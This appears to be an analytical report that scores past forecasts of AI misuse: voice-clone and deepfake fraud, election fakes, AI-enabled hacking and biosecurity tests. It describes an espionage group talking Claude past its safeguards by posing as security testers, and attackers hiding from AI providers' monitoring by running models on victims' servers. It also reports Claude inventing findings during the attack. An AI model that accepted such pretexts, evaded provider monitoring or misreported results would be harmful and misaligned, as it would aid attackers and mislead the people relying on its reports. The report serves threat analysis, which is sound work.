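Tailored phishing is the threat whose arrival is hardest to date. The forecast was that software would read a victim's online profile and write emails in the style of the victim's friends. The security company ZeroFox had already demonstrated a similar program, which wrote personalised tweets and got many people to click. ChatGPT made this kind of writing easy for anyone, but it came out only three months before the forecast's deadline. Criminals may have used AI text earlier without anyone noticing, since it is hard to tell whether a person or a program wrote a well-written email.

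The report argued that AI would let attackers send personalized messages in bulk. Early misuse involved much more bulk content than personalized content. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. They found 44 instances of AI being used to produce or spread content at scale, but only seven of AI being used to tailor it to particular targets.

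The political scenarios were least accurate where they required the most from the technology. In December 2019, Facebook removed a network of accounts with AI-generated profile photos, which required only still images. A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender was used in a real attack in March 2022, but it was poorly made and few people seem to have believed it. Surveillance was the exception. In the month the 2018 report was published, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang that combined personal data and flagged people for possible detention.

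In one of the report's physical-attack scenarios, a cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots into the building, recognises the finance minister and explodes. Nothing like this had happened by the deadline. Drones did attack a speech by Venezuela's president in August 2018, but people were flying them, and the report noted that Islamic State had already launched drone attacks. The Venezuelan attack would count as a success for the forecast only if the definition didn't require AI. Armies have moved faster than terrorists, and Israel reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021. One likely reason is that autonomy helps most when the radio link is jammed, which is more common on a battlefield than at a public speech.

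The report also missed one of the most common harms. It mentioned the face-swapped pornographic videos that spread in late 2017, but mainly as a sign that people might stop trusting video evidence. None of its 19 scenarios was about the people in the videos. In 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic. Marchal and colleagues' cases include 24 instances of sexual images of adults made without their consent and ten of sexual images of children. In the harassment cases, every target of the fake sexual images was female.

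### From cloned voices to fake video calls

Adobe demonstrated software that could put new words in a speaker's voice in November 2016, and other companies were selling voice cloning by the time of the 2018 report. The first known voice-cloning fraud came in March 2019, 28 months after Adobe's demonstration. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier €220,000 ($243,000) within the hour, and he did. The scammers called again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then he was suspicious, because the reimbursement hadn't arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

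The evidence that AI was involved is limited for such a well-known case. It is largely that the victim recognised his boss's accent and the "melody" of his voice, and that a fraud expert at the firm's insurer judged AI to be involved after cloning his own voice with a commercial product and finding that the result sounded real. A good human mimic is hard to rule out. A Europol official told the newspaper that earlier cases might have gone unreported or undetected.

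In a much larger case, a bank manager approved transfers of $35 million in January 2020 after a call in what investigators believed was the cloned voice of a company director. The case stayed out of the news until Forbes reported it in October 2021. Seven months after the transfers, Techdirt's *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020) warned that the next big financial crime might involve deepfakes, although such a crime had probably already happened.

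Fraud using fake video took longer to appear. Researchers had shown in 2016 that they could control another person's face on video in real time. In June 2022 the FBI warned that people were using deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs, apparently to get inside company networks. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with what looked like several colleagues. Hong Kong police believed the scammers had prepared the footage beforehand, so the fraud may not have required live impersonation. Prerecorded deepfakes had been around since late 2017, a lag of about six years.

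Scammers were routinely using AI by 2023 at the latest. Marchal and colleagues count 22 cases of impersonation for fraud in a 15-month period, including AI imitations of celebrities promoting cryptocurrency schemes and of relatives asking for money.

### How much money is involved?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in its series to count complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million. They account for 2.2% of all complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

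| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | All reported losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
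| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise, in which someone poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, is the category closest to the 2019 voice fraud and the Arup case. It accounts for only 3% of the AI-linked losses, while investment fraud accounts for 71%. The typical expensive AI scam seems to be an investment pitch in which chatbots keep up thousands of conversations and fake celebrities endorse the scheme. Scams in which someone poses as a relative in distress, which also get a lot of press, cost victims a little over $5 million. People over 60 filed 14% of the AI complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

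These losses come from complaints that mention AI, and AI didn't necessarily cause them. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved, so the true figure could be much higher. The figure could also be an overestimate, because a victim of a worthless "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI even if the scammers never used any. The breakdown by type of crime leaves out about 40% of the AI complaints, though only around a tenth of the losses. Because the count began in 2025, it can't yet show a trend.

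Larger figures are mostly extrapolations. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. It therefore seems to have applied the same correction for unreported crime to both, so its AI estimate adds no independent evidence.

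The consultancy Deloitte projected in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Most of the 2023 figure can't be AI fraud, because it is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year. News stories still often present the projection as a forecast of AI fraud.

European figures are less specific. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime describes criminals using AI for fraud but gives no total for the losses. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported £1.17 billion in fraud losses for 2024 but didn't say how much involved AI.

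### What an expert ranking got right

In February 2019, University College London's centre for future crime brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government to rank AI-enabled crimes, and the results were published in 2020. Small groups sorted the crimes on four scales: harm to victims, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers added the first two scores to measure impact and the last two to measure likelihood. They then ranked each crime by the lower of the two sums, so a very harmful crime that nobody could carry out would rank low.

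Fake audio and video of real people came top, a month before the British energy firm lost its money. Five other crimes made the highest group:

- Tailored phishing and AI-written fake news are both now in use, though it is hard to tell how much phishing is really tailored.
- Disruption of AI-controlled systems has barely begun, with indirect prompt injection the nearest example.
- Large-scale blackmail was supposed to work by searching stolen data for secrets. The FBI's 1,764 AI-related extortion complaints involved only $2.9 million in losses, and they may be mostly cruder threats.
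- Driverless vehicles as weapons have not appeared, although the groups rated such attacks highly achievable.

The ranking covered up to 15 years, so the last of these could still arrive by 2034. It ordered threats by concern and gave no probabilities, so only the order can be wrong, not the date.

The forecast was least accurate in its reasoning about money. The participants gave impersonation its lowest score for profit, partly because they thought it would work better on individuals than on institutions. The FBI figures suggest that it did, but that this didn't make it less profitable. Investment fraud, which mostly targets individuals, produced about twenty times the AI-linked losses of business email compromise.

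### How much skill did the misuse take?

Nearly nine in ten of the misuse cases that Marchal and colleagues studied involved people using an AI system's ordinary abilities, such as generating an image or a voice, and most required minimal technical expertise. Nearly all the attacks on AI systems themselves were research demonstrations. The study found only two exceptions, and neither was a serious crime. In one, artists added invisible changes to their pictures to spoil them as training data. In the other, somebody offered the public an uncensored chatbot.

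The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from content (21%) and fraud (18%). Research and testing made up 15%. These are shares of 249 labels, since one case could involve several tactics.

The study relied on misuse that journalists noticed, and skilled attackers are better at avoiding notice. It is therefore good evidence that unskilled misuse was widespread by early 2024 but weak evidence that skilled misuse was rare. The study, written by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, also acknowledges that impersonation may simply attract more press coverage than other misuse.

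The finding about skill helps explain an earlier warning that looked like a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared malicious use. It released larger versions over the next nine months, studying the risks between releases, and said in August that misuse of one version could change its plans for the next. Its partners showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, from jihadism to anarchism. But by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it released the full model. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the careful release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

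OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 probably did not prevent much misuse. Two graduate students built and released their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and other laboratories had published larger models by November. No well-documented wave of abuse followed the full release. GPT-2 could write a convincing paragraph but tended to become incoherent in longer text, and using it took some programming. OpenAI predicted in November that misuse would become more likely as the output grew "more reliable and coherent", which was a good forecast. Content farms and fake personas built on AI text became common in 2023, soon after ChatGPT removed both obstacles. An analyst scoring the warning after nine months would have called it a false alarm, and that is still the fairest verdict for GPT-2 itself.

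### Election deepfakes

The 2018 report's scenarios included realistic videos of leaders saying things they had never said, and personalised messages sent to voters in swing districts. By 2024 there were real cases of politicians' speech being faked. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024 a robocall in President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary.

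The wave of deepfakes that many people expected in the 2024 elections did not come. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes collected worldwide by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, which has an interest in the answer, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Neither finding measures whether fake content changed anyone's vote, which could depend more on one well-timed recording than on the total number.

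The forecasts were also partly wrong about who would be responsible. The 2018 report focused mostly on hidden operators and authoritarian governments, but some of the political content in Marchal and colleagues' cases came from the candidates' own campaigns. A Philadelphia sheriff's consultants used AI to invent positive news stories about her, and an Argentine presidential candidate's staff used it to portray him as a soldier in battle.

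The report also suggested, less prominently, that convincing fakes would make it easier for people to deny real evidence. This came true in a simple form that doesn't require using AI. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI.

### Why does fraud move so quickly?

The 2019 voice fraud shows most of the reasons. The victim paid within the hour, and the money went from Hungary to Mexico and then to other accounts. Criminals had needed years to find a good way to collect ransoms, but those who committed bank fraud already had accounts and couriers in place, and voice cloning only gave them a new way to start the fraud.

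Scammers also lost little when an attempt failed. When the third call made the victim suspicious, the scammers missed out on a second payment but kept the first, and investigators never identified a suspect. The average loss in the FBI's AI complaints was about $40,000. If an attempt costs $10, a scammer who makes that much from each success breaks even when one attempt in 4,000 succeeds. By contrast, a terrorist group that fails to grow a dangerous microbe has lost months of work and risked discovery.

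Voice-cloning software also supplied the technical skill. A security researcher told The Wall Street Journal that nobody needed a PhD in mathematics to clone a voice. The attacker still has to choose a victim and tell a plausible story, but fraudsters were already good at that. The fraud requires nothing like the practical laboratory experience that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked.

These advantages explain the quick first use better than they explain what came next. Video fraud offered the same easy payments and low risk as voice fraud, yet took about three times as long to produce a famous case. A Europol official said in 2019 that criminals are more likely to adopt AI where it makes their attacks more successful or more profitable. They had little reason to hurry, because the old methods still worked, and an ordinary email asking for a change of bank details was already very profitable.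 In 2025, 99% of reported losses from business email compromise came from complaints that did not mention AI.

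## Did AI-enabled hacking arrive when forecasters expected?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published forecasts about AI and hacking in January 2024 and May 2025. They are easier to score than most because they include dates and rough probabilities. Both were mostly right about what attackers would do with AI, but they overestimated how much special data and custom-built models attackers would need. The hardest judgement to score is that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027". In November 2026, Google reported an attack that it believes ran without human involvement. Whether the NCSC was wrong depends largely on what "advanced" means.

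### How the NCSC expresses probability

British intelligence analysts share a yardstick that ties each phrase to a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

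The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who puts the chance at 38% has to round it. If the NCSC uses "unlikely" consistently, about three in ten of the events it calls unlikely will happen, so one such event happening doesn't show that the forecasting was bad.

### What the NCSC predicted

In January 2024, the NCSC forecast the next two years in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It expected AI to mainly help attackers deceive people, for instance by writing phishing emails without the usual spelling mistakes. It judged that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" and highly likely to be restricted to attackers with good training data, expertise and money. The NCSC expected finding flaws and writing exploits to "continue to rely on human expertise", so any benefit there would go mostly to people who were already capable.

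A table in the assessment gave the expected uplift for three kinds of attacker. For malware and exploits, the most capable states had a realistic possibility of uplift, while organised criminals would get minimal uplift and novices moderate uplift from a low base. Novices would gain most in phishing and similar deception. None of the three would gain much in lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

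The 2024 assessment is hard to prove wrong for two reasons. It assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", and people can always argue about whether a breakthrough has happened. It also proposed treating more numerous, complex and damaging attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. That is a poor test because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

By May 2025 the NCSC's main concern had moved from phishing to software flaws. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* made three groups of predictions that matter here:

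- Automation: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", and skilled people would "need to remain in the loop".
- Finding flaws: AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws. It was highly likely to help skilled groups find zero-days, if they could adapt AI models or build their own.
- Who would benefit: "only highly capable state actors" would get the full potential of AI in advanced operations in the near term, but AI hacking tools were highly likely to reach a wider range of attackers.

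The NCSC also called technical surprise "likely", which on its own probability yardstick means a better than even chance.

### The first AI-run espionage campaign

Four months later, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, exploiting them and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets, decided which data to take, and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it.

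People's share of the work depends on how one measures it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the longer jobs also took longer to review, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic's overall estimate was 10 to 20% of the effort, which it inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Both percentages may understate people's role, because one decision to approve an attack can matter more than thousands of automated scans.

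The campaign fits the NCSC's prediction about automation quite well, because it still needed people. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to full automation.

The NCSC was also right that a capable state would be first, but the group didn't rely on the resources the NCSC had emphasised. The 2024 assessment had treated high-quality training data as essential for sophisticated attacks. The group instead used a commercial model and mostly open-source tools, and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic had already done the expensive training, so the group mainly had to connect the model to existing tools. Other groups could copy that much more easily than they could build a model.

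### An AI-built exploit that may never have been used

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups were planning a mass attack together. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool but still required a valid password. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

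Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence that a model helped write the exploit is stronger, because the code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, all typical of AI models. The evidence that a model helped find the flaw is that it was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which language models are better at noticing than older scanning tools. But a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code.

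It isn't clear what stopped the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with it. Google said only that it may have stopped the attack, but The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* states as fact that Google stopped it before it started. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI harms, also describes the attack as stopped. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. This case was a hazard if Google found the exploit before it harmed anyone, and an incident otherwise.

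The result also depends on the scheme used to rate software flaws. Before Google stepped in, the flaw would have been rated "none" under SSVC but arguably "Attacked" under CVSS, which also counts private attack tools. On the four-stage scale, criminals had reached first use if preparing a zero-day attack with AI is enough, but perhaps not if they must use an AI-built zero-day against a victim. Whether the case was a hit or a false alarm depends on which of these standards is applied.

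That choice matters less for the NCSC's May 2025 prediction, because it concerned attackers' ability to find and exploit zero-days. The exploit fulfils that prediction a year after it was made, even if nobody used the exploit. It also came only about four months after the end of the period for which the NCSC had expected organised criminals to get "minimal uplift" in this area. There may have been earlier cases, since Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that there were probably many more such zero-days than Google could trace. This is plausible because attackers can easily delete the kind of comments that revealed this one.

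### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

By September 2026, criminals were running attacks with teams of AI agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) summarises a Google report on a financially motivated group that used a multi-agent system to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. A security team that reviewed its alerts only once each morning could have missed the attack until it was over.

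Google made a stronger claim in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for new patches to widely used software, worked out what flaw each one fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google's analysts found the system on a server the attackers had left exposed, and concluded that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The targets seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites.

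There are good reasons not to call this attack advanced, since it used flaws that already had patches and targeted ordinary websites. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that a comment in one of the attackers' files called the system a "pilot", and that Google found that AI attack tools of this kind leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google also considered the mechanics of these intrusions unchanged and saw their speed and scale as the new problem. It is also unclear how much of the attack was automatic. Otto reports that Google believes AI ran it end to end, but the finding quoted above covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The server also held scripts for later steps, which a person may have started.

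The narrow reading of the NCSC's forecast is fairer. The NCSC separately predicted that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, so "advanced" must refer to something harder. But a reader who took the forecast to mean simply that attackers would still need skilled people until 2027 was wrong after 18 months, at least about ordinary websites.

Attackers now routinely use AI agents to carry out much of an attack, with or without human approval. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, an open-source tool made for legitimate security testing. Attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare and energy. Google has seen both criminals and suspected Chinese spies using similar tools. This kind of attack went from first known use, in September 2025, to routine use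 in about a year, compared with about eight years for public-key extortion.

AI has also made public demonstrations less informative. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits within days. Most didn't work and were probably written by AI. An analyst who counted any posted code as a proof of concept would have moved both flaws up a stage because of code that didn't work. The proof-of-concept stage is still somewhat useful if somebody tests the code first, but testing takes time, and attackers with an automated system may need only a few hours.

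### Scoring the forecasts

The table covers the NCSC judgements that come closest to being testable.

| Judgement | Made in | Probability | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced uses of AI before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | No publicly known case | Right |
| Sophisticated uses only by groups with good data, expertise and money | January 2024 | Highly likely | State-sponsored group in 2025, but with a commercial model | Partly right |
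| AI helps attackers exploit known flaws | May 2025 | Almost certain | Automated exploitation of patched flaws in 2026 | Right |
| AI helps skilled groups find and exploit zero-days | May 2025 | Highly likely | Criminals' exploit, May 2026 | Right |
| AI hacking tools reach more kinds of attacker | May 2025 | Highly likely | Criminals and spies using open-source tools by autumn 2026 | Right |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | May 2025 | Unlikely | Automated attack on ordinary websites, reported November 2026 | Depends on "advanced" |
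| Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences don't improve | May 2025 | Realistic possibility | No agreed way to measure it | Can't be scored |

Five judgements remain after excluding the one that was partly right and the one that can't be scored. With each probability set to the middle of its range, their average Brier score is 0.045 if the November attack doesn't count as advanced and 0.125 if it does, so the interpretation of "advanced" can nearly triple the measured error. Both scores are better than what answering 50% every time would have produced.

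This is a modest achievement, because three of the five were safe predictions that AI would help attackers do things they already wanted to do. A bolder forecaster who gave those three 90% and the other two 10% would have scored 0.01 on the narrow reading and 0.17 on the broad one. The NCSC's caution made its score slightly worse if its predictions were right and limited the penalty if they were wrong. The automation score is provisional, since "to 2027" could mean the start of that year, less than a month away, or its end.

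The NCSC was least accurate about who would benefit. It expected states to be well ahead in advanced operations, but criminals were preparing an AI-assisted zero-day attack eight months after the first known state campaign. The NCSC correctly predicted wider access but didn't indicate that criminals would follow states so soon.

Official UK warnings have since become more urgent. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC titled a December blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which is blunter than anything in the 2025 assessment.

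But the evidence of harm is less settled than the warnings suggest. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to the surge in flaws that companies were finding and fixing, while Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Google, however, counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, twice the monthly average earlier in the year. Both accounts may be right if "corresponding" means equally steep, or if more exploited flaws haven't yet led to many more victims in Britain. Neither account shows how many of the attacks involved AI.

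The NCSC's *Cyber chief* also makes a new dated prediction, warning of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Press accounts differ on the probability. Martin quotes "highly likely" from the agency's warning about AI-powered malware, while the headline of Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, has only "likely", one step lower on the yardstick. The meaning of "AI-powered" is a bigger problem. If it covers any malware that a criminal wrote with an AI assistant, almost any ransomware attack on a hospital or water company before the deadline could fulfil the prediction.

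### The 2018 forecast of automated flaw discovery

The 2018 report on malicious AI also predicted that, by February 2023, software would learn from past flaws to find new ones faster and help write exploits. The first good evidence of this is the criminals' zero-day of May 2026, just over three years after the deadline. Most of the report's fraud and media scenarios also came late.

A second case matches the scenario's wording even more closely. Google saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains records of more than 85,000 real flaws, which a Chinese website collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on gives the model past cases to reason from, so nobody has to train a new model on them. This is another reason the NCSC's emphasis on training data became outdated. Google described the activity as experimentation, so it isn't evidence of an attack.

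Another 2018 scenario was that AI would adapt to a target's behaviour during an attack. Claude did this in the 2025 espionage campaign, about two and a half years after the forecast's deadline. The forecast was right about the direction but too early by roughly half the forecast period, a much smaller error than in most famous cyber predictions.

Demonstrations did come before criminal use, but the lag depends on which demonstration you measure from. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. The first criminal use came nearly ten years later, but the contest programs worked on simplified software and didn't use language models. In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. The lag from that announcement was 18 months.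 This shorter figure is more useful for planning because it concerns the same kind of AI that the criminals probably used, but in 2018 nobody could have known which demonstration to measure from.

### What security companies said at each stage

Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, written after Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure, proposes a five-level scale for AI malware. At Level 1, attackers experiment with AI; at Level 2, they adopt it for routine tasks; at Level 3, they build it into attacks; at Level 4, AI leads attacks with human oversight; and at Level 5, AI agents run campaigns alone. Of the 11 cases the company placed on the scale, three were at Level 1, three at Level 2, four at Level 3, and one, the espionage campaign, at Level 4. The company called that case contested because people still made some of the decisions, and it found no verified example of Level 5.

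These levels measure how much of the work AI does, not how far a threat has moved toward real use. Two of the four Level 3 cases were testing tools, HexStrike-AI and Villager, while one of the Level 2 cases was a tool that a Chinese state-sponsored group was developing with AI. An unused tool can therefore rank above one that belongs to an active spy group. The criminals' zero-day of May 2026 would probably be only Level 2, since AI seems to have helped with research and code while people planned the attack.

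The scale predicted the direction of AI-enabled hacking fairly well but not its timing. Recorded Future expected tools like HexStrike to become normal in attacks and to need less human help, but gave no date. In May 2026, Google reported that a suspected Chinese group had used HexStrike against a Japanese technology company. Recorded Future had found no attacks at Level 5, the top of the scale, but this didn't show how soon they would appear. The automated attack reported in November, about a year later, was arguably a small example.

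Other companies described the same period differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced "a new operational phase" in which attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations. Recorded Future judged that most examples were experiments or modest improvements on old techniques. Both descriptions were fair, because Google was reporting first use and Recorded Future was pointing out that routine use hadn't arrived. But a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought they disagreed about the facts.

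Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, published in mid-2026, reported that, to the company's knowledge, malware carrying its own AI model was still theoretical and nobody had found a real attack that deliberately corrupted a language model. It described attacks run mostly by AI as "still rare in the wild", a judgement that was out of date within a few months. Sophos also classed AI-generated malware as seen only in controlled demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with its own examples, including an attacker who used AI to write tools for breaking into Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026.

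The judgement about malware with its own model still seems to hold, but, as with Slammer, attackers have found a way to get a similar benefit by a different method from the one predicted. Malware with its own model would not have to send requests to an AI company, which might notice them. In September 2026 Google reported that a Chinese-linked group was suspected of running an openly available model on its victims' cloud computers. Attackers who do this can hide their activity from AI companies without having to fit a model into their malware.

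### What existing categories miss

Anthropic's data suggest that catalogues of attack techniques leave out what makes some AI-assisted attackers dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

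Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but the categories did little to identify the worst attackers. The espionage group had a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, which means the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in risk. The espionage group stood out because its AI agents linked the techniques together and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK has no category for this.

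The finding is probably right, but the method makes it look more conclusive than it is. Guru and colleagues extracted techniques from written summaries and then matched them to ATT&CK. This process is bound to leave out behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't name. Their score also increases with the model's contribution, so an attacker who hands most of the work to AI will tend to rank high by design. Their main example of dangerous coordination is a single group.

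The data also allow a rough check on the NCSC's 2024 table. The NCSC had expected little uplift in lateral movement, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for it. It had expected AI to help less with malware development than with phishing, but 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware. These figures count requests and don't measure how much Claude helped. The sample also naturally includes a lot of programming, because 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a programming tool.

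The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose these accounts from a larger set of bans because they had enough detail on them to analyse, so the percentages don't describe AI-assisted hackers in general.

The gap in the categories matters more than the trend for maturity taxonomies, because they can't assign a stage to a threat they don't list. MITRE's ATLAS deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, and Sophos points out that attacks carried out with AI are peripheral to it. An analyst in 2025 could therefore have found that every technique in the espionage campaign was mature and familiar, but found no entry showing that the combination was new. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE that would help with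 similar cases.

### How much depends on companies' own evidence?

Nearly all the evidence for these milestones comes from companies that sell AI or security and see only part of the activity. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Google sees misuse of its Gemini models and the break-ins that its Mandiant investigators handle. It judged that the criminals behind the May zero-day hadn't used Gemini, but did not name the model they had used. Neither company can see attackers who run open models on their own or stolen computers until somebody finds a server or a victim.

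These blind spots affect the scores. The NCSC's prediction of no advanced uses before 2025 fits the public record, but an intelligence agency could have secretly made such use of AI earlier. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because more careful attackers would enter the record later or never. Anthropic noticed the espionage group partly because its activity was so sustained, and Google found the automated system because its operators had left a server exposed.

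Commercial interests mostly favour dramatic claims. One sentence in the summary of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces both the shift to autonomous attacks and Google's product for defending against them. Anthropic argued in its espionage report that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Recorded Future counted four "first-ever" claims about AI attacks between July and November 2025, and one of them, a supposed AI ransomware program, turned out to come from an academic project. Recorded Future's sceptical article also ends by recommending the company's own malware-tracking service.

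Still, some disclosures embarrassed the companies that made them. Anthropic had to admit that a foreign spy group had talked its model past its safeguards, which makes the basic facts more credible than the claim that the attack was the first of its kind. Government evidence also supports parts of the record. Ukraine's cyber emergency team linked Russian military hackers, with moderate confidence, to a 2025 program that used AI to generate its commands, and the FBI confirmed in its alert that attackers are using AI agents widely.

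The NCSC has no product to sell and can see classified intelligence, but it also draws on information from industry. When the NCSC and Google agree that AI is changing hacking, they may partly be relying on the same cases, so the NCSC's judgements may not be a fully independent check.

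## Do laboratory tests of AI show when misuse becomes practical?

Companies and governments test AI models to find out whether they are dangerous before an attacker misuses them. Some tests consist of written questions. Others measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. On the four-stage scale, a strong result on either kind of test counts as a demonstration at most. In biology, the two kinds have given conflicting results. AI passed a difficult written test more than five years before most forecasters expected, but months later it gave beginners in a real laboratory much less help than forecasters expected.

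### The written test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image to interpret. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write it to test practical knowledge that is hard to look up. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

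*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. The institute asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030, according to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

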